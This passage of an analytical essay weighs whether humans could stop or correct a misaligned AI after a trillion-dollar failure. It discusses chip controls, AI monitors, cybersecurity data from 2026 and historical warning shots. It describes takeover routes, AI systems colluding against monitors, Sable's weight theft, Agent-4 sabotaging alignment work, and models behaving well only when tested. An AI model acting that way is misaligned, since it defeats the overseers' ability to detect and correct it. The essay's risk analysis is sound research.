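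In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on more sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. In their scenario, he says, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which is not how people have usually behaved. He borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect to happen. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail will withdraw their money and make it fail. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could set off political conflict well before any AI system was able to take control.

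The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss how one institution might restrain another and explain why they doubt it would work. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised resistance. His argument gives reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A society in bitter conflict over AI might pass strict laws, but it might also be too divided to act when a misaligned system did something dangerous.

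Garfinkel pointed out that a fully automated company might be a network of many separate AI systems, more like an institution than a mind. He said he felt more optimistic about a world in which power-seeking came from the way such systems interact, because measures like keeping a human in the loop seemed more promising there, and Carlsmith agreed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to remove the human from the loop. A rule requiring every competitor to keep a human in the loop would help, since nobody could then gain an advantage by removing the human.

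### Whether anyone would pull ahead

Aschenbrenner's argument fails if one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, because no rival could then restrain it. Carlsmith considers this plausible even without a sudden leap by a small developer. An actor with a realistic lead might turn it into dominance if AI gives rapidly growing advantages in science, strategy and economic output. He accepts that he has to explain why no human institution has ever taken over the world. His suggested answers include the greater power of future technology, much faster change and a long-run tendency for power to become more centralised.

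Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of other corporations, with the Chinese state putting vast resources into its own effort. This gives Aschenbrenner some support, but the number of competitors doesn't show how long their capabilities will stay close. If AI systems become ten times more capable by some measure each year, a developer with a six-month lead has about three times the capability of its nearest rival. If they improve a hundred-thousandfold in a year, the same lead makes it about 300 times as capable.

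Aschenbrenner's review gives his views as of July 2021, and he has since predicted a pace like that. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024 after working at OpenAI, he argued that AI as capable as people at most mental work was plausible by 2027. He thought AI systems could then take over AI research and make a decade of progress in algorithms, about a hundred-thousandfold gain, in a year or less. He also argued that superintelligence would give the country that led in it a decisive military advantage.

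In 2021 he had allowed for two routes to doom, one of which was a sudden leap in capability. By 2024 he expected something close to that. He still thought alignment was solvable, and he worried a great deal about an authoritarian state winning the race, which is a danger from people rather than from misaligned AI. The essays give no new figure for the disempowerment step, so we can't assume he now agrees with Carlsmith. But he gave the 20 percent estimate when he expected rivals to have time to catch up, and he later forecast that they would have much less.

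## Whether human defences could stop a misaligned AI system

Aschenbrenner based his 20 percent estimate partly on rivalry among AI systems and partly on people's ability to stop a dangerous system directly. He thought they could cut off its supply of chips, order other AI systems to fight it, defend their computers and, if necessary, use their armed forces. Carlsmith answered him point by point and kept his own estimate at 40 percent.

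In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The book tells the story of a fictional AI system called Sable, which steals its own weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the planet. Kraus points out that people could have strengthened the obstacles in Sable's way. Its developers could have been more cautious when it began thinking in a language they couldn't interpret, and both the company and the biology laboratories could have had better security.

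That is a fair criticism of the story. But Carlsmith's fifth claim assumes that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, so some of the barriers Kraus recommends must have failed or never existed. The fifth claim depends on the defences people still have at that point.

### Cutting off the chips

Aschenbrenner thought the hardware that AI systems run on was an especially good target. If a system started wreaking havoc, he wrote, the US Navy could stop further chip shipments and missiles could destroy its data centres. He thought a system would need most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power to take over, and he couldn't see why people would let it have that much.

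Carlsmith agreed that tracking chips would help people notice and respond to the biggest AI projects. His main objection was that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips for several months to train a system, and each copy then needs ten chips to run. Someone who seized 1,000 chips could never have trained the system, but they could run 100 copies of it. Carlsmith thought a trained system could be a serious threat with a small share of the world's chips, and it might also improve its software to get more out of them. The defenders' chips would be less useful if nobody knew how to build an aligned system that could compete.

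Chip controls work better before training than after it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use them that way, through an international treaty that Kraus describes as monitoring most high-performance AI chips and shutting down any research that could lead to superintelligence. A treaty adopted after a trillion-dollar disaster would come too late to prevent the training of the systems that caused it, but it could still stop people, or the systems themselves, from training stronger ones. That would matter a lot, because Carlsmith's idea of correction includes keeping the problem from recurring.

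Someone also has to decide to cut off the chips, and Carlsmith thought Aschenbrenner made this sound too easy. Misaligned systems could buy computing power, hack into it, or deceive and threaten the people who own it. The dangerous project might belong to a government or a respectable company. Officials might not be sure that anything was wrong, or might be unwilling to accept the political or military consequences of acting, and there could be too many projects to interfere with them all. Firing missiles is a plausible response to a rogue system in a rented warehouse, but a much worse one if the data centre belongs to a country with nuclear weapons.

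In the extreme case, a system has left copies of itself on computers all over the world. Carlsmith mentions in his report that people might be unable to destroy every copy without shutting down the internet or destroying all existing computers. Either step is physically possible but would do enormous damage, so a government would have to be very sure of the danger before trying it.

### Ordering one AI system to fight another

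Rival AI systems might restrain each other without human direction, but Aschenbrenner thought people could also direct them. He said that alignment might be hard, but it shouldn't be very hard to tell one system to fight another, for example by countering its hacking, its disinformation or its robot army.

Carlsmith doubted that using AI systems to fight a misaligned one would be any easier than alignment. If nobody has solved alignment, the defending system will also try to grab power in some circumstances. To make it fight the way they want, people need to control its opportunities and incentives, and he considered that challenge "closely continuous" with making the system safe in practice. Wanting it to win makes the problem worse, because people then have a reason to give it more autonomy, resources and capabilities, which it may keep once the fighting stops.

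A less ambitious approach is to have AI systems watch each other. Kraus suggests that cheap, fast language models could continuously read a more powerful system's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. These monitors don't need an army or a budget, so they avoid much of Carlsmith's objection. But a model simple enough to trust may not understand what a much smarter system is doing. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that people wouldn't know how to keep any of the systems on their side, so the agents could collude and leave humans out. Kraus replies that preventing widespread collusion might not require perfect alignment.

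A related idea is for one AI system to truthfully expose another's deception. Carlsmith thought people should try to encourage this, but he counted it among the measures that would work only for a time, if at all. People would have to offer the informer something it wants more than what it could get by keeping quiet, and that offer has to grow as the chance of a successful takeover rises.

### Armies

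Aschenbrenner thought a system would need control of all the world's militaries to take over, because one large enough opposing force could stop it. In response to Carlsmith's comparison with climate change, he said that countries may handle a slow problem badly, but they united to defeat Nazi Germany, which was a far worse threat.

The Nazis were easy to recognise as enemies, though. Misaligned systems might be harder to recognise, because Carlsmith expects their goals to be alien rather than evil and thinks they could gain much of their power peacefully. An army is much less help against a supplier that everyone depends on than against an invasion.

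Open war could also go differently from a war between countries. Carlsmith notes that an AI system might have no "return address", meaning no territory or population that an opponent could threaten in order to deter it. It could keep backup copies of itself, diseases wouldn't affect it, and it might survive conditions that would kill people. Humans would have advantages too, such as a world full of infrastructure designed for human use.

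In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith gave a reason for optimism about the military that he didn't give Aschenbrenner. He doesn't expect armed forces to put all the nuclear weapons in the hands of the first advanced AI system they get. Institutions were slow to adopt electricity and self-driving cars, and he expects similar delays with AI, mostly because of bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology. Delays would help because a system could use an automated weapon by hacking into it, but would need the crew's cooperation to use a weapon that requires one. It is unclear how long militaries will keep those crews, given the competitive pressure to replace them.

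### Advantages other than intelligence

Levinstein thought Carlsmith had paid too little attention to advantages humans might have besides intelligence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* questions the standard argument's claim that AI systems would accumulate more power and resources than humans because they would be far more intelligent. Among people, at least, intelligence is only loosely linked to power and wealth. Rich countries aren't run by their best mathematicians, and much of the world's wealth belongs to people who inherited it.

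Humans would also start with nearly all the resources a misaligned AI system would need. They own the land, factories and power stations, their signatures make contracts valid, and billions of them can do physical work. The system would have to get access to these resources by buying, stealing or persuading, which would be a substantial barrier if it were only somewhat more capable than people.

But humans don't hold these advantages as a group. Soares points out that anyone with an internet connection can get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work without meeting them. Carlsmith's report also lists promises, ideological appeals and blackmail as ways to get people to cooperate. AI systems' lack of hands protects humanity only if people refuse to do physical work for them, and some people wouldn't refuse.

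Each person a misaligned AI hires might expose its plan. If each worker has a 1 percent chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, a plan that needs ten workers stays secret about 90 percent of the time, and one that needs a thousand almost never does. This estimate overstates how well humans are protected, because a clever AI would split the work so that nobody saw much of it, and officials might ignore the reports. Even so, humans' advantages should be strongest against plans that need a lot of visible physical work, such as building chip factories or raising an army, and weakest against plans that need a few people and a very good idea.

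### How much thinking alone could achieve

Soares expects the dangerous plans to be of that second kind. Much of his strategic thinking is about decisive strategic advantage, and he distinguishes an AI system that makes a lot of money on the stock market from one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. He thinks the main bottleneck to gaining such an advantage is very probably deep, high-quality thinking. People have found powerful tricks in the laws of physics, such as electricity and nuclear fission, and living things show that extremely fine-grained engineering is possible. He believes that a system good enough at design could use existing laboratories and hired help to carry out its designs.

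He also thinks people would have a more delicate task than a misaligned AI system would. To end the danger, they would have to use AI to prevent any other AI system from destroying the world, and then hand control to some process that could be trusted to use the future well. A system that doesn't care about people has a wider choice of cruder and more destructive actions.

Soares also expects these abilities to arrive suddenly. He argues that a technology whose design is 90 percent finished doesn't have 90 percent of its effect. He also says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Carlsmith wasn't convinced by the first point, because many technologies start out bad and improve. The first planes, in 1903, flew only hundreds of feet, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross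 the Atlantic. He found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive, and thought it plausible that a model ten times larger could think in a much better way. If so, defences that worked against one generation of AI might be of little use against the next.

Carlsmith's main doubt was about what an AI system's thinking would let it do. The frightening ways he can imagine a system gaining a decisive strategic advantage tend to involve exotic technology or engineered diseases, especially combined with nearly unlimited hacking. Without those, he said, "the stories get harder to tell". A system that relied on persuasion, economic productivity or seizing ordinary weapons would have more trouble, particularly if it couldn't hack into whatever it liked. He conceded that methods nobody has thought of yet are a large category, plausibly the largest. Soares replied that abilities such as unlimited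 hacking and advanced biotechnology are easily enough to support the argument, and he considered the case pretty open-and-shut.

Part of the disagreement is about how much physical experimentation new technology needs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would rely on simulation, get more out of existing data, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that these methods could greatly speed up research, but still thinks inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might be hard, especially for a system that is only moderately superhuman.

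Soares also said he was using a narrower concept of a dangerous AI system than Carlsmith's, one that can think deeply enough to reach the "Scary Stuff". A reader who finds Soares convincing about such systems should give the fifth claim a very high probability only if they also think that a trillion dollars of damage would usually come from them. Soares does think so, which is why he expects few trillion-dollar warning shots.

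Carlsmith has since described decisive strategic advantage as the extreme case of a wider problem, in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to seek it or because people succeed in restricting what those systems can do. He thinks we may well be able to avoid giving a single system a decisive advantage, but that this wider vulnerability will be much harder to avoid if AI development continues unabated. In that situation, the defences discussed here would have to keep working against systems that kept improving.

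### Attack and defence in software

Aschenbrenner thought a misaligned system would need hacking to gain control of infrastructure and militaries, and he expected defenders to have many narrow but very advanced AI tools for protecting their computers. Carlsmith agreed that tools which really prevented hacking would help greatly. But he suspected that planning would help with hacking, as with other routes to power, and that attackers might have the advantage in any case. He described cybersecurity in 2021 as "pretty non-great".

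Soares thought narrow tools would fall behind. He believes any system that can design something complicated that works in the real world must already be planning in some sense, because it has to concentrate on the few questions that matter to the result. Carlsmith wasn't sure. He pointed out that squirrels evolved to store nuts for the winter without working out what else would help them survive it, and that a program can carry out clever plans in a computer game and nowhere else. Soares agreed that finding a narrow system like that should immediately become the top priority if it could do the work needed to save the world, but he didn't expect this to be feasible.

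Researchers have studied whether attackers have a built-in advantage. Carlsmith pointed Aschenbrenner to a 2019 paper by Garfinkel, his fellow reviewer, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* In its simple models of cyberattacks and ground invasions, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Cheap AI that helped attackers and defenders equally could make software less secure for a while and much more secure later. As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use any flaw that it finds and the defender misses. If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can expect about 9 usable ones. If each finds half, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90 percent, the number falls back to 9, and at 99 percent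 it is about one.

This reassuring result assumes that both sides are equally good at searching. If a misaligned system finds 95 of the flaws while the defenders' tools find 50, it has about 48 left to use. The result also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw it finds, and the record of 2026 bears on that assumption.

### Software flaws in 2026

CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, grew very quickly in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November. Another tracker had slightly under 98,000 the next morning, up from 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

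Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, and this share has stayed stable. That is partly good news for defenders, but at that share, if the total roughly doubles from 48,150 to 100,222, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from about 670 to about 1,400.

Defenders have had trouble fixing software flaws as fast as AI finds them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes a ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the total in that ledger at 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

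Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 217 flaws fixed and 4,866 more reported to the people who maintain the software, a fix rate of about 4 percent. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives only 0.6 percent, which is too harsh because developers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. Some of the reports are also wrong or not worth acting on. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck.

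Even 4 percent probably understates what defenders are doing. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products and quietly patch.

For the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, the table shows how many the attacker can expect to use, depending on how many each side finds and how many of its own findings the defender fixes in time.

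| Share of flaws each side finds | Defender fixes all it finds | Defender fixes half | Defender fixes 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 49 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 87 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 95 |

In this model, better searching on both sides eventually helps the defender only if the defender fixes more than half of the flaws it finds. Below that rate, every improvement in AI's ability to find flaws leaves the attacker with more of them. The real fix rate may rise as maintainers catch up, and AI can also write patches. But somebody still has to check each patch and install it on machines that people depend on, and faster searching doesn't speed up that work.

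Glasswing also bears on Aschenbrenner's hope for narrow tools, because the defenders are using Mythos, a general-purpose model, rather than a specialised bug-finding program. This isn't quite a failed prediction, since he counted human-level language models among the help that people would have. But defenders may end up relying on the same kind of system they would need protection from, and if that system were misaligned, its knowledge of their software would give it an advantage over them.

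### From software to power

These figures are some evidence about Soares's view that thinking is the main limit. AI has made one kind of expert thinking much easier to get, and the people using it to defend software have run into other limits, such as the time and attention of volunteers. Attackers also seem to face other limits. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. That may be shifting. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

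But the attackers in these statistics are mostly people with ordinary criminal or political aims. A thief who can already get into enough companies has no reason to exploit another thousand flaws. A system trying to gain power on a large scale might want many more flaws, or might need just one in the right place. Exploitation figures also include only detected attacks, and a capable misaligned system would try hard to avoid detection.

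Counting flaws also gives a trivial bug the same weight as one that opens a power station's control system. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that security teams should prioritise flaws by whether attackers are using them, how exposed the affected machines are and what a breach would do to the business. Defenders who did this well could leave most flaws unfixed and still be fairly safe from today's attackers, but they would be less safe from an AI system that could work out how to use the flaws everyone else had ignored.

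Even if software had no security flaws, Carlsmith's other routes to power would remain open. An AI system that couldn't hack a bank or a ministry could still earn money, or give officials advice so good that they stopped checking it. Nobody keeps a public count of such cases.

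## Whether failures would come early and slowly enough to correct

Most of the defences Aschenbrenner listed work better with advance warning, because banning a kind of AI system, securing software and moving weapons out of a system's reach can take months or years. Carlsmith's 40 percent therefore depends on whether a large failure would leave people in control and with time to act, and whether they would use that time well. Soares and Kokotajlo were pessimistic about both, and Kokotajlo saw many ways in which a useful warning shot might never come.

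### How narrow the band is

Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, because he expects dangerous abilities to arrive suddenly. He says developers might spend years getting from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey in some field, then pass the important threshold in a weekend. He also said a trillion dollars isn't a huge amount of damage these days and offered to discuss ten trillion instead, which would leave even fewer systems in that range.

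Carlsmith was sympathetic enough to consider revising his fifth number, the 40 percent, though he gave no new figure. A revision would raise it, because if trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment usually come together, assuming the first makes the second more likely. He also cited the narrow band as a reason to doubt the worldwide moratorium that Aschenbrenner hoped for.

The band looks wider if the damage comes from many systems, which Carlsmith's fourth claim allows. A thousand incidents costing a billion dollars each would satisfy it, and none of the systems involved would have to be anywhere near capable of taking over. Damage also depends on where software runs as well as how clever it is. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which involved no intelligence, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost large American companies an estimated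 $5 billion. Soares's argument is strongest for a single system that becomes dangerous by inventing things.

However, a thousand small incidents would probably frighten people less than one big one. Banks and shops already treat some fraud as a cost of doing business, and they might come to treat thefts by AI systems the same way.

Carlsmith's own example of a warning that would work is much more extreme. He imagined a rogue system that crashes the financial system, tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon and kills 50 million people. Humanity stops it only by turning off the internet and destroying many of the world's computers. After that, he could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster. The warning most likely to change people's minds would come from a system that had nearly won. Soares agreed that a disaster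 like Carlsmith's might be enough, but thought the target was too narrow to hit.

### How much time the band would give

Garfinkel asked about piecemeal and sudden losses of power because he thought the difference probably mattered for people's ability to correct course. He had argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice AI systems developing the wrong goals well before the results are catastrophic, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways.

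Carlsmith took two cases most seriously, and even the more gradual one would take less than about five years. In that case, incentives, human disadvantages and failures to coordinate would all push power towards misaligned systems. Five years isn't long for governments to pass and apply a law. The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements due to apply later.

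The time between the first serious failures and a possible takeover matters more than the gap in capability between them. Suppose a system has to become ten times more capable, by some measure, to get from doing a trillion dollars of damage to taking over the world. If capability triples every year, that takes just over two years. If it grows a hundredfold each year, it takes six months. At a hundred-thousandfold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner later thought possible for progress in algorithms, it takes about ten weeks. A warning that gave developers ample time to respond at the slowest of these rates would be nearly useless at the fastest.

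Carlsmith expected researchers to work with APS systems for years and gain relevant evidence about how the systems fail. He also thought developers could release a system to a few users, watch it and withdraw it, so it was misleading to picture them pressing a "big red deploy button" with no idea what will happen. Soares thought that once AI could contribute significantly to AI research, the remaining period might last three months or three years, but that this difference would matter much less than how well people had prepared beforehand.

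### A scenario with no survivable disaster

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how people could lose control quickly. In the scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. By September 2027 it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and its copies there make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

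Agent-4 doesn't share the company's goals. Researchers find that adding noise to its calculations makes it better at some alignment research, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks the concerns to the press, and a committee of company and government officials must decide what to do. In one ending, it votes six to four to carry on with quick fixes because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The successor makes itself very useful, gains control of nearly everything and kills humanity in 2030. In the other ending, the committee slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and has researchers build systems whose reasoning people can read.

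In the first ending, misaligned systems don't do a trillion dollars of damage until people have already lost control. The only warnings are some strange laboratory results and a news story. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth claims come true at about the same time, as Soares expected.

The vote also resembles a scenario Soares predicted in 2021, in which a team found its system drawing up plans to kill all humans and retrained it until it no longer seemed to. Carlsmith replied that if the head of a leading lab literally saw such plans, the reaction would be much bigger than that. He was less sure about subtler bad behaviour, and said that competition between developers would matter too. Agent-4's behaviour is subtler, and its developer has a rival close behind.

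A detailed story is less likely to come true than the general claim it illustrates. When it was published, *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for such systems, with median estimates somewhat later. The story depends on AI doing most of the research, the developer keeping its best system in-house, and a rival being close enough to frighten officials. If any one of these were missing, people would probably have more time.

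### Whether people would see the warnings

Developers can also miss a warning because the system behaves well whenever they test it. Carlsmith describes an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop his simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, he measured the organism's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced too fast. The test stopped working because the organisms, without understanding what was happening, evolved to stop reproducing during it and start again afterwards.

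Today's AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, which collects the organisation's rougher research, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. They often noticed that an environment looked fake, or that a task was a trap designed to tempt them.

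A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave well because of it, but it could, so good results on alignment tests are weaker evidence than they used to be. There were still warnings as of late 2026, with developers continuing to report misbehaviour by their own agents. But Carlsmith notes that the most worrying kind of misbehaviour, in which a system behaves well in testing while planning to seek power later, can appear only in fairly sophisticated systems, which leaves less time to respond.

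### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published data that bears directly on take-off speed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text in the first stage of its training. He proposed that companies use this measure to inform shared safety standards.

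*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. On a logarithmic scale, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A year of progress on this measure at the recent rate would have taken about seven years at the earlier one.

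The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If it solved those problems and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, the loss would fall steeply for a while without any lasting change in the pace. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat. Nine months of data from one company can't show which explanation is right.

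Other evidence makes it less likely that catch-up is the full explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability over time and checked how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration by April 2026, driven by reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem step by step before answering. Much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on that stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two accelerations therefore seem to have partly separate causes.

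Neither shows that AI has begun to improve itself in a runaway loop. In METR's *Notes*, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a July 2026 paper that models whether feedback from AI research could be strong enough to keep accelerating progress, which remains an open question. Earlier in the year, Thomas Kwa used a simple eight-parameter model to forecast that AI would do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. If he is roughly right, the 2070 deadline in Carlsmith's fifth claim hardly matters, because even a slow takeover would have nearly 40 years to happen. But the time between a first disaster and a much stronger system could be short.

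Companies could deliberately give themselves more time. Pachocki proposed that each lab adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's loss curve, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. This is more foresight than Soares expected from AI developers in 2021. But the proposed limits would be voluntary, and a company that ignored them could overtake those that kept to them.

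### What people did after Covid-19

Even if a warning shot came, Soares thought people would fail to act on it. He called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. In 2021 he bet that the world would neither ban gain-of-function research on viruses nor build and maintain the means to produce vaccines quickly. If civilisation couldn't stop research with dubious benefits and only a handful of academics in favour of it, he saw no reason to expect restraint over AI, which has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling.

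Soares has mostly been right so far. In May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and suspended it in the United States until officials had written stricter rules. This was a real restriction, but it came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the suspension covered only federally funded research. The same month, the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, leaving its rules on sharing virus samples and vaccines for later negotiation. In August 2025 the American health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the technology had produced Covid-19 vaccines in under a year.

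Earlier attempts to restrain the research didn't last either. Flu researchers agreed to pause some of their most controversial experiments in January 2012 and resumed about a year later. The American government stopped funding certain gain-of-function studies in October 2014, after a series of laboratory accidents, and lifted the pause in December 2017. The 2012 pause is probably the closest precedent for AI companies agreeing to hold back.

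People still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory, whereas a disaster that an AI system had obviously caused would give campaigners a much clearer case. The pandemic also showed that governments can act drastically once a danger has arrived, since many ordered people to stay at home within weeks. They did much less to prevent the next pandemic. Correction, as Carlsmith describes it, requires people both to respond to a failure and to prevent the next one.

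### Nuclear accidents

Carlsmith replied to Soares by citing Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed how countries treated nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 killed nobody, but it led to stricter regulation and a new industry body to oversee safety. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after Chernobyl, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990.

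The accidents only partly explain nuclear power's decline. American companies had begun cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. France kept opening new reactors through the 1990s. Even at Chernobyl, operators ran the last undamaged reactor until December 2000.

The backlash has since weakened. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. That month, Trump set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told regulators to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, which closed in 2019, agreed in 2024 to restart it to supply power for Microsoft's data centres. Still, the caution lasted about four decades in some countries. If the response to an AI disaster in 2035 were as durable, it would last until about 2070, long enough to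 make Carlsmith's fifth claim false.

AI would be harder to give up, though. A country that closed its reactors could burn coal or gas instead and lose little to its rivals, while a country that stopped developing AI would expect others to overtake it. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in that respect, and neither accident persuaded the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. Reactors are also large, few and easy for inspectors to find.

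Carlsmith's other example of a strong reaction to small incidents was self-driving cars. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The correction was limited to one company, and its competitor Waymo kept expanding. That was reasonable for robotaxis, but correcting only one AI developer would be dangerous if every developer's systems had the same fault.

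### Excess caution about vaccines

There have also been later developments in the vaccine cases that Aschenbrenner used as evidence of excess caution. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among about 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. In May 2022 they restricted the vaccine to a small group of adults, and in June 2023 they withdrew its authorisation at the company's request.

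In early 2021, after approving vaccines, Britain began a human challenge trial of the kind Aschenbrenner had wanted in 2020. Researchers gave the virus to 36 young volunteers. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill. The trial came too late to speed up the first vaccines, so his complaint still stands.

Regulators were able to pause the vaccine within days because they already had the power to order a pause and a system for collecting reports of side effects. They are also more likely to be blamed for harm from a product they approved than for deaths that a quicker approval would have prevented. An AI company can use a powerful system internally for months without any comparable check, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

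Aschenbrenner and Soares can both be right about the pandemic, because governments were very cautious about vaccines but did little about research on dangerous viruses. Governments seem to be cautious mainly about products they already regulate and whose harms the public can see. An AI system that a company sells to hospitals is quite like a vaccine, but one that it uses privately for AI research is more like a virus in a laboratory. In *AI 2027*, the trouble starts with private research.

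The response took days for the vaccine, a year and a half for Italy's referendum, and more than five years for the American limits on virus research. If an AI developer needed two years to get from a trillion-dollar failure to a system that could take over, a response as fast as either of the first two would come in time. If it needed ten weeks, only one as fast as the vaccine pause would, and that pause covered a single product in one country.

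### Warning shots as a separate number

Nanda advised Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate variable. A reader could do this for the fifth claim by estimating three probabilities: that the trillion dollars of damage leaves people in charge and able to respond, that their response then fails, and that humanity is disempowered if the damage is instead part of a takeover already under way. The example below sets the third at 95 percent.

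Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the failure is survivable. If it is, there is a 26 percent chance that people respond badly enough to lose power anyway, and if it isn't, there is a 95 percent chance that they lose power. The estimate for the fifth claim is then 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.95, or about 40 percent. These inputs are illustrative, chosen to reproduce Carlsmith's 40 percent, and the other rows of the table show how the estimate changes with different inputs.

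| Assumptions | Failure is survivable | Response fails | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen to match Carlsmith | 80% | 26% | 40% |
| Narrower band | 30% | 26% | 74% |
| Worse response | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Both | 30% | 70% | 88% |

Two people could thus put the fifth claim, disempowerment, at about 75 percent for unrelated reasons, and the number alone wouldn't show which reason each had. One thinks disasters would rarely be survivable, and should pay attention to evidence about how quickly AI is improving. The other thinks people would fail to act on the warning, and should care more about how governments responded to Covid-19 and Chernobyl.

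Splitting the estimate also sets a minimum for it. If only 30 percent of trillion-dollar failures would be survivable, disempowerment is at least 67 percent likely even if people always respond perfectly. To reach the Good Judgment panel's 5 percent, a forecaster would have to be about 95 percent sure that the failure would be survivable and expect people to respond almost perfectly, unless they thought that takeovers already under way would often fail. Knowing how governments behave doesn't help superforecasters much in judging whether the failure would be survivable.

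## What incidents with deployed AI systems show about detection and response

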